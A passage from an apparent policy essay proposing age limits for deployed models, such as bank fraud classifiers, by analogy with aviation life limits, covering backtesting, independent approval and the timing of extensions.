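Evidence that a model will keep working is the hardest to provide. Engineers can simulate decades of flights on an airframe in a few years, but nobody can test a model on next year's fraud. The closest substitute is to test an older model, or a new one trained on older data, on today's payments. If a model trained on data from three years ago still works well, a two-year-old model can probably stay in use for a while longer. This test can't predict the effect of sudden changes, so extensions should be short.

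Someone other than a model's main users should approve its age limit. The FAA lets its designees review much of the supporting data but approves the limits itself. A bank could give the decision to the team that checks model risks, which has less to gain from avoiding the work of switching models.

The bank also has to decide on any extension early enough to replace the model before the limit. If moving to a new model takes six months, the bank should decide by month 18 of a 24-month limit.

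The burden of an age limit depends on how many sound models reach it. Most of the commercial models in the census of retirements were retired within two years, so a two-year limit would rarely have forced a provider to retire a model early. It would matter more for models whose owners can keep them indefinitely, such as a bank's own classifier, a hospital's risk score or a downloaded open-weight model. These don't go out of service when a supplier releases a new model, and some have stayed in use long after anyone last checked whether they still worked.
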